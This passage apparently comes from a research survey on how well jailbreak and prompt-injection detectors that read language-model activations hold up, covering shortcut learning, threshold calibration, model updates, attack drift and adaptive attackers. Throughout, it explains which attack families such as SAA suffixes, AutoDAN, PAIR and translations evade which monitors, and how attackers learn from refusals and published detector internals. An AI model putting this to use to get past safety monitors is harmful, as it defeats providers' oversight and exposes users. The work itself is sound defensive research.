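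Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Giving small datasets more weight in training lowered the results on unfamiliar datasets by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula. Balancing the attack categories lowered them by 0.8 points, and balancing attacks against benign prompts made almost no difference. Training the probe so that its features would not reveal the dataset raised the results by 0.4 points, but the effect was unstable. Setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero helped most, raising the results by 0.7 points.

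The remaining remedy is to remove the information that identifies the dataset. Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify it, and accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. So the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, because role-play wording, for example, is both a mark of certain datasets and a real feature of many jailbreaks. The effect varied between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a dataset of injections through tools.

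Knowing about shortcuts doesn't make them easy for a defender to fix. Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates more realistically how a detector will do on unfamiliar prompts, but only if the datasets differ from each other in the way that future prompts will differ from the training data. It also doesn't measure how well the detector handles attackers who adapt to it, as Fomin acknowledges.

### New methods with the same requests

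Leaving out a dataset changes many things at once, including the format, payloads, attack methods and labels. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues varied only the method. They rewrote 300 harmful requests using each of 35 jailbreak methods. Together with the plain requests, this gave 10,800 prompts, which they ran on five open models.

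Their probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, not whether a prompt is an attack. When every method appeared in both the training and test data, the best probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. When the researchers left the ten most successful methods out of training one at a time, accuracy on the missing method was often worse than chance. On four of the five models, the average for each type of probe was between 41% and 64%, though these averages appear to include one run with no method left out. The exception was Ministral-8B, which the paper describes as having no explicit safety training, where the averages were 74% to 79%.

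Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt. Another possible explanation is closer to shortcut learning. On Ministral-8B, the best method succeeded more than 90% of the time and the median one 26% of the time, so a probe can predict success fairly well just by recognising the method. This stops working when the method is new. Under either explanation, good results on known methods don't carry over to new ones, even though the payloads are the same.

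A similar test on a different kind of attack gave nearly perfect results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the paper's detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. All of these attacks have the same goal, which may make a new family easier to recognise. The benign prompts in training and test also came from the same set, so the test doesn't show how AdvGuard would handle unfamiliar benign prompts, such as the Enron emails that Fomin's probe had trouble with.

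### New requests with the same kind of framing

FrameShield, the detector in *Hiding in Plain Text*, deals with the opposite case, in which the framing is familiar and the goal is new. It splits a model's activations into one part for a prompt's goal and another for its framing, and flags the prompt if the framing part differs too much from those of about 1,200 benign prompts. Since the score ignores the goal, a new goal shouldn't affect detection much.

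To test this, the researchers omitted some categories of goal, such as fraud or cybersecurity, from the benign reference set and measured accuracy on those categories. The simpler version of FrameShield, which uses the model's last layer, averaged 73% accuracy over eight models and 72% on the omitted categories. The change on individual models ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 11.

The other version chooses the layer that best separates sample benign prompts from sample harmful ones. It started higher, at 81%, and fell to 74%. Accuracy dropped from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna-13B. This version therefore lost most of its advantage on new goals, perhaps because the best layer for familiar goals wasn't the best for others.

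The comparison is rough. The figures for familiar goals are identical to the paper's main results on its full benchmark, so the two sets of prompts probably differ in difficulty as well as in goal. The researchers also say they left the new goals out of the reference set, but don't say whether they left them out of the training data for the network that separates goals from framings. However, GPT-4.1 wrote most of both the benign and the harmful prompts, often with similar fictional settings, which makes it harder for FrameShield to succeed just by recognising where a prompt came from.

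FrameShield's results are compatible with those of Kirch and colleagues because the two tests represent different attackers. The FrameShield test simulates someone who copies a public role-play template and inserts a new request, which the simpler version of FrameShield handles about as well as familiar requests. The test by Kirch and colleagues is closer to someone who keeps the request and switches to another jailbreak method, and in that test the probes often did no better than chance.

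## How thresholds, reference examples and model updates change what is caught

A detector can miss published, unaltered attacks because of data its developer fixed when building it. The leave-one-out tests couldn't show this, since each held back a dataset, a method or a type of request. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues instead vary the detector's own data, while their attacker submits public jailbreak prompts unchanged and never adapts to the detector.

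### Reference data and calibration data

Most detectors that read a model's internals depend on two sets of data. The reference set contains labelled examples that affect the score, either because the detector compares each prompt with them or because it learned its weights from them. The calibration set contains only benign prompts and determines the threshold. If s(x; R) is the score of prompt x given the reference set R, and α is the false-alarm budget, the detector flags x when

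s(x; R) > τ, where τ is the score that only a share α of the calibration prompts exceeds.

Changing the calibration set moves the threshold but not the scores. The scores of both attacks and benign prompts can change if the reference set does, and the threshold can then change as well. So two services running the same detector code on the same model may flag different prompts if their calibration or reference sets differ.

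### How MTK scores a prompt

Most of the experiments use MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics), a detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. Its reference set has 800 benign prompts, 200 of which sound harmful, and 800 malicious prompts, which are plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks.

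The idea is that a jailbreak combines a harmful request with wording that gets the model to comply. Its activations should therefore be close to those of harmful requests in some layers and close to those of benign prompts in others. An ordinary prompt's activations should stay close to those of benign prompts in every layer.

At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then takes the k nearest benign prompts (ten by default) and averages their positions in the sorted list. If m_j is the number of malicious prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest benign one, then

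average position = (k + 1)/2 + (m_1 + … + m_k)/k.

Suppose k is 3 and the six nearest reference prompts, from nearest to farthest, are benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign. The benign prompts rank 1, 3 and 6, so their average rank is 3.33. If the three nearest had all been benign, the average would have been 2. The average rises when malicious prompts are closer than some of the three nearest benign ones, and it doesn't depend on the exact distances.

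MTK repeats this at every layer and passes the resulting list of averages to an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. The forest is trained on lists from benign prompts, and the final score measures how unusual the new list is. A high score means that the prompt differs from typical benign prompts, but not necessarily that it is close to malicious examples.

Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2. In their test on the suffix attack GCG, MTK caught 93% of attack prompts when the false-positive rate was limited to 5%, 74% at a limit of 1%, and 19% at 0.1%.

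### Thresholds from the wrong benign prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four internal detectors and a perplexity filter on twelve public attack families. The internal detectors were MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect (which looks for activations associated with refusal) and a linear probe trained on MTK's reference set. The tests used Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters.

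The researchers set each threshold in two ways, both with a nominal budget of 5%. One used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The other used about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had sent to a chatbot. The table shows the results on Llama-2, with TPRs averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | FPR on real-user prompts with the Dolly threshold | TPR with the Dolly threshold | TPR with the real-user threshold |
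|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Across the four models, MTK with the Dolly threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign ToxicChat prompts instead of the intended 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but not to 27%. The small calibration set doesn't explain the excess either, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. On WildChat, a second collection of real-user prompts, the Dolly thresholds exceeded the 5% limit in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

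For MTK and the linear probe, part of the explanation is that Dolly also supplies some of the benign reference examples. Other Dolly prompts resemble those examples and get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

A developer who tests MTK on Llama-2 with Dolly prompts would measure a TPR of 96.5% and an FPR of about 5%. After launch, MTK would flag nearly a quarter of harmless prompts from real users. To bring the FPR back to 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold, which would lower the TPR by almost 40 points. MTK would then catch 18 of 42 prompts from nanoGCG, a version of GCG, down from 39. The detector would seem to have lost effectiveness on known attacks, even though the attack prompts had not changed.

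Other detectors also have trouble staying within a false-positive limit. *SALLIE* (2026), a paper on an internal detector of the same name, reports that one version flagged 6% of benign text prompts in the final test, although the researchers had limited its false-positive rate to 0.1% on validation data. Most of the false alarms came from two benign datasets, one of them Dolly, so curated prompts aren't always easier for a detector than other benign prompts. Whether a limit holds depends on how well the calibration prompts match the prompts that the service will receive.

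### High AUROC with a low catch rate

Calibrating on real-user prompts lowered MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection still varied widely between attack families. Each cell in the next table gives MTK's AUROC followed by its TPR at the nominal 5% FPR budget. SAA is another suffix attack, and the Zulu prompts are harmful requests translated into Zulu.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
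|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high TPR, but the result for SAA on Llama-3 is still extreme. If attack and benign scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would give a TPR of about 63% at a 5% false-positive rate, because many attacks would score well above their average. The SAA scores are instead bunched below the threshold, so MTK misses nearly all of the attacks.

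Bunching also makes the TPR very sensitive to the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK's TPR on SAA rises from 11.4% to 100% when the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. A slightly different sample of calibration prompts could therefore determine whether MTK misses most SAA prompts or catches all of them. On Llama-3, the failure depends less on the threshold.

A detector is likely to catch either almost all or almost none of a repetitive attack family, because near-identical prompts tend to get near-identical scores. Such families may therefore not always be easy to catch, although the results on attacks built from a seed suggested that they are. The SAA prompts in this test are very repetitive, sharing one underlying request and differing mainly in the suffix. PAIR's prompts are more varied, and MTK caught most of them on every model.

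Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts, each with a different harmful request, and MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the misses came from the suffix and not from the use of a single request.

MTK's ranking explains much of this. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, fewer malicious examples ranked ahead of the benign neighbours for SAA prompts than for benign prompts, so by this measure the attacks looked more benign than the benign prompts did. The pattern reversed on Mistral, where MTK caught every SAA prompt.

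MTK isn't the only detector with such gaps. Tehabsim and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family with 50 or more prompts and an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, no internal detector had a mean TPR above 41.6%. The linear probe reached that figure on Llama-3 but caught no SAA prompts. MTK's mean AUROC of 0.962 on the same model was the highest in the study, yet its mean TPR was 17.4%. The perplexity filter did worse on average, with a mean TPR of at most 17.1% on any model, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. A detector that is weak on average can therefore be worth keeping if it catches an attack family that better detectors miss.

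*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a milder version of the gap on two other monitoring tasks, one of which was predicting refusals. The monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at a 5% budget they detected only 64% and 72% of the cases. A third benchmark had only 23 independent benign examples for calibration, too few to set a reliable threshold even for a 10% budget.

### Tuning to one known family

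The best evidence on tuning a detector to a known attack family comes from an experiment on MTK's reference set. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. Each time, they retrained the isolation forest and reset the threshold to a 5% budget. They averaged the results over three reference sets.

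| Model | SAA: original set | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like examples | Other 11 families: original set | Other 11: control | Other 11: SAA-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

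Tuning raised the TPR on SAA from about zero to 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but it lowered the mean TPR on the other families by six or seven points. With two other versions of the SAA-like examples, the TPR on SAA was again 100% on both models, and the mean for the other families was between 72.8% and 76.2% on Llama-3 and between 42.1% and 44.7% on Vicuna. On Llama-2, the mean for the other families also fell, but just as much in the control, so the SAA-like examples probably didn't cause the drop.

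Tuning made detection much worse on Mistral. The TPR on SAA did not improve in any of the three versions, and in one it fell to zero. The mean TPR for the other families dropped from 47.2% to between 9.5% and 13.8%. MTK had already caught many SAA prompts on this model, which left less room for improvement on SAA but doesn't explain the drop for the other families.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which attacks the service receives. Suppose that a share p of the attacks on Llama-3 are SAA and that the rest are evenly divided among the other families. Tuning adds 99.8 points to the TPR on SAA and takes 5.8 points from the TPR on the rest, so it raises the overall TPR if

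99.8p > 5.8(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 5.5%. If SAA later becomes rarer than that, the tuned detector catches fewer attacks than the original did. All twelve families are public, so a defender can lose ground on some known families by tuning to another, without any attacker inventing anything.

It isn't clear why detection gets worse for the other families. The SAA-like examples replaced 200 harmful requests that may have helped MTK recognise other attacks. They may also have raised the scores of some benign prompts, which would require a higher threshold for every family. Adding the new examples without removing the old ones would help distinguish these explanations. However, a larger reference set does not always improve detection. When Zhang and colleagues doubled theirs from 800 to 1,600 examples per class, the average AUROC on three attacks fell from 0.938 to 0.906.

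Even random changes to the reference set can greatly affect detection. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference examples many times while keeping the test prompts fixed, and the TPR on SAA with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. These redraws are weaker evidence than the planned replacements, because the differences between reference sets weren't consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling test prompts. Still, a single draw can overstate a detector's performance. Among about 50 random seeds for each model, the one in MTK's released code gave the best mean AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth.

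Small defects in the reference data can also affect detection. The Llama-2 reference set contained three formatting errors from one of its source datasets, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Over 50 draws, MTK separated SAA from benign prompts better when the reference set contained more of these errors (a rank correlation of 0.83). Replacing the errors with ordinary malicious examples lowered the AUROC on SAA, so part of MTK's ability to recognise SAA on this model was accidental.

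These percentages may not hold for current commercial detectors. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the replacement experiment covers only MTK. The researchers had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and HiddenDetect to all four, so their results may understate what those methods can do. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate a particular service's traffic, and the TPRs measure the share of attack prompts detected rather than harm prevented. The replacement experiment is still strong evidence that the trade-off can happen, because it changed only the reference set and kept the attacks and the model the same.

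### When the protected model changes

A detector that reads a model's activations is tied to one version of that model. After an update, the same prompt produces different activations, but the detector still uses the weights and threshold set for the old ones. A filter that reads only text treats a prompt the same way whichever model answers it.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, presented at ICLR 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's embeddings (its internal summaries of a text) and then disturbed the embeddings slightly. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so a developer who monitored confidence alone could easily miss the failure.

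However, the researchers added artificial noise to the embeddings of two small Qwen models instead of testing real updates, and they used a classifier for toxic news comments, not jailbreaks. They acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of real changes as an open question.

The noise was also larger than the paper suggests. The abstract describes a noise level of 0.02 as a turn of about 1° in the embedding, but in the paper's formula for random noise, 0.02 is the typical change in each of 896 dimensions. The combined change has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31°.

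The paper also reports an AUROC near 50% for one type of disturbance that added the same small vector to every embedding. This result is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged.

Real updates can turn a model's internal directions about as far as random noise does, but with much less effect on a probe's performance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts turned by 30° to 35°, but the AUROC of a probe trained on the original model changed by no more than about 0.01. This is probably because a real update moves similar prompts in similar ways, whereas random noise moves each prompt differently and scrambles the probe's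 ranking of them.

An update can preserve the order of the scores and still make the threshold wrong. If the threshold is 3 and the update adds 0.5 to every score, a benign prompt that used to score 2.6 now raises an alarm, although the AUROC is the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this on 16 real updates of public models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% FPR on the old model, and applied the same probes and thresholds to the new one.

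In ten of 18 tests, the false positive rate (FPR) at least doubled. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came with the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version. The true positive rate (TPR) also rose in all ten tests, so the immediate effect was more false alarms, not more missed attacks. In one test, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the detector missed more attacks. Its TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5% on the same harmful prompts, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

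Nine of the ten increases came from updates that started from a base model without instruction training, so they are less relevant to a working chatbot. Of the eight updates that started from a tuned model, one doubled the FPR, the Mistral update halved the TPR, and six had little effect. The two groups also had different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the contrast to the type of update.

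Fine-tuning can also damage the ranking itself. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran 2,520 tests of unchanged probes on modified versions of two models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests. Light fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Across all updates, the probe that detected harmful prompts lost a median of ten points in TPR at a 1% FPR. Duan's figures pool six layers of each model, whereas Shire and Kim's main tests use only the layer that worked best before the update. This difference may explain why the AUROC barely changed in Shire and Kim's results.

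An updated model usually still contains the information that a probe needs. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 tests, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If only the threshold is wrong, the defender may not need to retrain the probe. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts on the updated model and used the scores to reset the threshold, which brought the FPR back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests where they tried it. For the update from base to instruction-tuned Mistral, resetting the threshold removed the extra false alarms but left the TPR at 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update.

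## What changes once attackers and developers respond to a known attack

Attackers can lower a detector's catch rate without inventing anything, simply by using some variants more and others less. If p is a variant's share of the attempts on an attack surface and c is the detector's catch rate on that variant, then

catch rate on the surface = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on one surface, 900 with variant A and 100 with variant B. The detector catches 99% of A and 40% of B, for a total of 891 + 40 = 931 attempts, or 93.1%. Attackers then learn that B works better, and they make the next 1,000 attempts with 300 of A and 700 of B. The same detector now catches 297 + 280 = 577 attempts, or 57.7%.

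The detector has not changed, so a defender who reran the original test set would measure 93.1% again and might conclude that nothing was wrong. To see what happened, the defender has to break down live traffic by variant.

Gaps of this size between attacks are common. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) presents RTV, a detector built for Llama-3-8B. At a nominal 5% false positive rate, RTV caught every prompt from five of nine public attack families, but only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. It would catch 90% of attack prompts if all nine families were equally common, but 76% if PAIR rose to half of all attempts and the other eight shared the rest equally. These figures are rough because the test had only 50 prompts per family.

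### When the model learns to refuse

Developers respond to known attacks too, usually by training the model to refuse them. This leaves the attempts as they were but changes which of them matter. If s is the share of a variant's attempts that would succeed against the model with no detector in place, then

catch rate on attempts that would succeed = (p₁s₁c₁ + … + pₙsₙcₙ) / (p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ).

Suppose each variant works on the model half the time, whether or not the detector catches it. Of the original 900 attempts with A and 100 with B, 500 would succeed without the detector, which catches 93.1% of them and lets 34.5 through on average. The developer then trains the model against A, whose success rate drops to 1%, while B still works half the time. Now only 9 attempts with A and 50 with B would succeed without the detector. The detector catches about 29 of these 59, or 49%, and lets about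 30 through.

| Situation | Attempts with A, with B | Catch rate on all attempts | Attempts that would succeed | Catch rate on those | Successful attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900, 100 | 93.1% | 500 | 93.1% | 34.5 |
| Attackers switch to B | 300, 700 | 57.7% | 500 | 57.7% | 211.5 |
| Developer trains the model against A | 900, 100 | 93.1% | 59 | 49.0% | 30.1 |
| Both | 300, 700 | 57.7% | 353 | 40.5% | 210.0 |

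So a falling detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that a service is less safe. After the safety training, the detection rate for attempts that would otherwise succeed falls by about half, but slightly fewer attacks get through.

The improvement is small because the detector already caught nearly all of A. If attackers respond to the training by switching just 15 of the 900 attempts from A to B, more attacks get through than before. Whether the training helps therefore depends mostly on how many attackers already know about B or can find it.

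Some real traffic looks like the third row of the table, with steady attempts and a more resistant model. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that toxic replies from chatbots fell significantly over time while users' attempts remained stable, and attributed the drop to newer models that are better at preventing jailbreaks. The study measured chatbots' replies, so it can't show how any particular detector's catch rate changed.

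### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Chatbot providers have the dated prompts that would show whether the mix of jailbreaks changes enough to hurt a detector, but they can't release them for privacy reasons. Piet and colleagues therefore built a substitute dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

The benign prompts came from real conversations in WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked and relabelled these because the existing labels were unreliable. The other 3,000 were simulated. Each combines a harmful request with one of 76 exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked.

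The researchers used votes to estimate which exploits attackers would choose. From 188 archived copies of the site, they estimated each exploit's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day. They then drew ten jailbreaks a day, assuming that half of attackers are novices and half are experienced. A novice's probability of picking an exploit is proportional to its net votes, while an experienced attacker's is proportional to how fast those votes are rising. For example, if an older exploit has 900 net votes and gains one a day, and a newer one has 100 and gains nine a day, a novice chooses the older exploit 90% of the time and an experienced attacker chooses the newer one 90% of the time, so each exploit makes up half of the sample.

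Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of this data and did not update it afterwards. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This is good evidence that a fixed detector can lose effectiveness on a known attack surface, because all the jailbreaks in the dataset are human-written, universal and a single message long, and the detector was trained on hundreds of them.

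The severity of the loss depends on the comparison. The detector clearly got worse, missing 27 times as many attacks as it used to, but it still caught 94.5% in the last month, which is better than most of the catch rates other researchers have measured on public attacks. At an FPR of 1%, it missed only 2.5% in the last month. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the figures for the last month come from a single run and results vary between runs. When the researchers trained the fixed detector ten times with different random seeds, its catch rate over the whole period was 95.8%, give or take two points.

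The loss may also come from very few exploits. Each of the 76 exploits appears an average of about 40 times in the simulated data, with different payloads. A 28-day window contains roughly 360 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 5.5% is about 20 prompts. One popular new exploit that the detector always missed would be enough to cause that many misses. This would fit the variant formula well, but it would be a different problem from the detector slowly getting worse on all exploits.

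The dataset probably exaggerates the drift because it dates each exploit to the day its votes peaked, even if the exploit had been on the website for months. A defender who read the site would have had some of the "new" exploits earlier. Piet and colleagues probably also understated the drift by assuming that attackers did not know about the detector and by leaving out optimised and multi-turn attacks. The votes reflect what people found effective against the chatbots of 2023, so the drift is a response to models and fashion, not to a filter. It was also slow enough for weekly retraining to keep up.

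### More recent evidence

The dataset ends in December 2023, and jailbreaks may not have kept changing at the same speed since then. *Mass-Scale Analysis* disputes the idea of an escalating arms race. It found that, by many measures of complexity, real jailbreaks are not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations and have not become so over time. This makes it less likely that ordinary users are producing ever more sophisticated attacks, but it doesn't rule out drift, because a new role-play template can be as simple as the one it replaces and still be unlike the examples the detector was trained on.

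*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor uses in a live service, suggests that novelty is the problem. It lists new jailbreak techniques and harmful topics missing from the training data as the two kinds of threat that most often get past the guardrail. The missing topics include requests for help with running gambling operations, which may be phrased plainly. So a guardrail in use can miss a lot even if no attacker has adapted to it. We can't tell from the list whether the guardrail's catch rate fell, or how quickly.

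Researchers in other areas of computer security have tested fixed detectors on later attacks, with very different results. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors for the domain names that malware generates to contact its controllers. These detectors missed a much larger share of malicious names as the gap between training and testing grew, and even those trained on 2023 data got much worse within a year or two. But *PP3D* (2025) tested a scam web page detector on attacks collected well after its training data, and the detector caught 97.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

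One possible explanation is how freely the attacker can change the attack. A generated domain name can be almost any string of characters, whereas a scam page has to look convincing to its victim, which may limit how far it can change. Jailbreaks are also constrained, because they have to work on the model. If this is right, a detector should remain more effective when it relies on whatever makes the attack work than when it relies on wording that an attacker can replace without weakening the attack. None of the more recent work tests this on jailbreaks by running a frozen detector on prompts labeled by date.

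### The filter and the adversary as a game

A defender who prepares only for drift may not be ready for adaptive attackers. In tests on malware detectors, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that retraining against drift barely reduced the success of deliberate evasion.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes the same point about spam. Methods for handling drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. The paper therefore treats spam filtering as a game between the filter and an adversary, each with its own costs and payoffs.

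Their filter is naive Bayes, which gives each word in an email a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights and blocks the email if the total is above a threshold. The adversary looks for the set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold with the least loss to itself. It makes them only if that loss is smaller than what it gains from getting the email through. For example, a spammer won't disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

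Next, the filter computes which spam messages the adversary could have disguised as each harmless-looking email, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the email is spam. A harmless-looking email is therefore more suspicious if a spammer could easily have made it from typical spam.

The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The adversary gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one unit for each word it added. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages with no adversary and all 481 once the adversary could add words. With those additions, the filter designed to account for the adversary missed 93 and raised no false alarms. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

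The setup behind these results favors the defender. Each side knows the other's costs, and the adversary wrongly believes it is facing the ordinary filter, so the adversary-aware filter can always anticipate the adversary's changes. A real attacker could adapt to that filter in turn.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take repeated turns, with the adversary adding words to its spam and each side learning from the latest round. When the adversary added words typical of legitimate mail, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The adversary then dropped them, so they became rare in spam and the filter stopped treating them as suspicious, which let the adversary use them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels instead of steadily declining.

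This suggests that a detector may also become less effective on a known attack when a defender tunes it to whatever attackers are doing now. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar trade-off without any attacker response, when tuning MTK to SAA lowered its catch rate on other known families. In the spam game, the cycle probably depends on the filter learning only from the latest round, so keeping older examples might prevent it.

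### What attackers learn and what they pay

The spam game assumes that the adversary knows all its options, which can't be true of most attackers in the example with variants A and B. An attempt with A works on the model half the time and gets past the detector 1% of the time, so an attacker needs 200 attempts on average to succeed once. With B, an attacker needs about 3.3. Anyone who knew about both and could use either would choose B, so most of the 900 attempts with A must come from people who don't know about B or can't use it.

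The mix therefore shifts faster when B is easier to find and share. Suppose each attempt takes one unit of time and risk, and finding B takes 1,000 units. B saves about 197 units per success, so looking for it is worthwhile for an attacker who wants at least six successes, but not for someone with a single harmful question. Universal jailbreaks matter so much to the argument because reusing and sharing them spreads the time and risk of the search over many successes.

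A provider can make each attempt take more effort, for example by closing accounts after repeated violations. If an attempt takes two units of effort instead of one, a success with A takes 400 units, and some casual attackers will give up. But switching to B then saves about 393 units per success, so those who continue have more reason to look for a better attack. If the search takes the same effort as before, the savings exceed it after three successes. If the attacker has to search by trying prompts on the service, the search also takes twice the effort, and the savings exceed it only after six successes, as before.

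It therefore matters a lot whether attackers can practise away from the service, which they can do if they have a copy of the detector or one similar enough. Otherwise, they have to learn from how the service responds. In spam filtering, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* criticised earlier work for assuming that the attacker knows everything about the filter, and presented efficient methods for learning enough about simple filters to attack them.

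An attacker learns from a refusal that something in the prompt was unacceptable, and learns more if they can tell whether the model or the detector refused. A provider could show the same message in both cases, but users with harmless requests would then also find it harder to understand what went wrong. With enough feedback, adapting can take very little extra work. In the small TAP experiment on Mistral-7B, the filter-aware version needed only 1.4 more rounds of rewriting on average to recover most of the success lost to the filter.

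Publishing a detector gives attackers even more information. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a preprint about an open-source library for detecting prompt injections, assumes that attackers have the code, the thresholds and the published test results. One of the library's detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks in a preliminary test, but none of 20 when the attacker used its published internals.

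Munirathinam points out that attackers still lack the data each deployment collects for itself, such as a record of suspicious prompts from each source. In one test, the library blocked a prompt because the same source had already sent ten more suspicious ones, each scoring just too low to trigger an alarm. Such a record makes probing harder, at least as long as the operator can tell that the prompts come from the same source. The test checked that the feature works as designed, not whether it stops real attackers.

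Combining detectors may also help. In another preliminary run, 20 attacks designed to evade one detector in the library all got past it, but the library as a whole caught every one. The attacks were not designed to evade the whole library, so the result shows only that the other detectors do not necessarily share one detector's weakness.

Keeping a defence secret also prevents outsiders from checking it. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including eight against prompt injection and twelve against jailbreaks in the two studies that Munirathinam summarises. An unpublished defence may have the same weaknesses, and its owner may not find out until an attacker does. JBShield's original tests, for example, were too easy. The reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings, but Derya and Sunar's adapted attack succeeded against the same detector up to 53% of the time in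 their main tests.

### A defence that makes attacks expensive

Adaptive attacks don't always clearly defeat a detector. After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built RTV and then attacked it themselves, with full knowledge of its reference data and threshold. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts.

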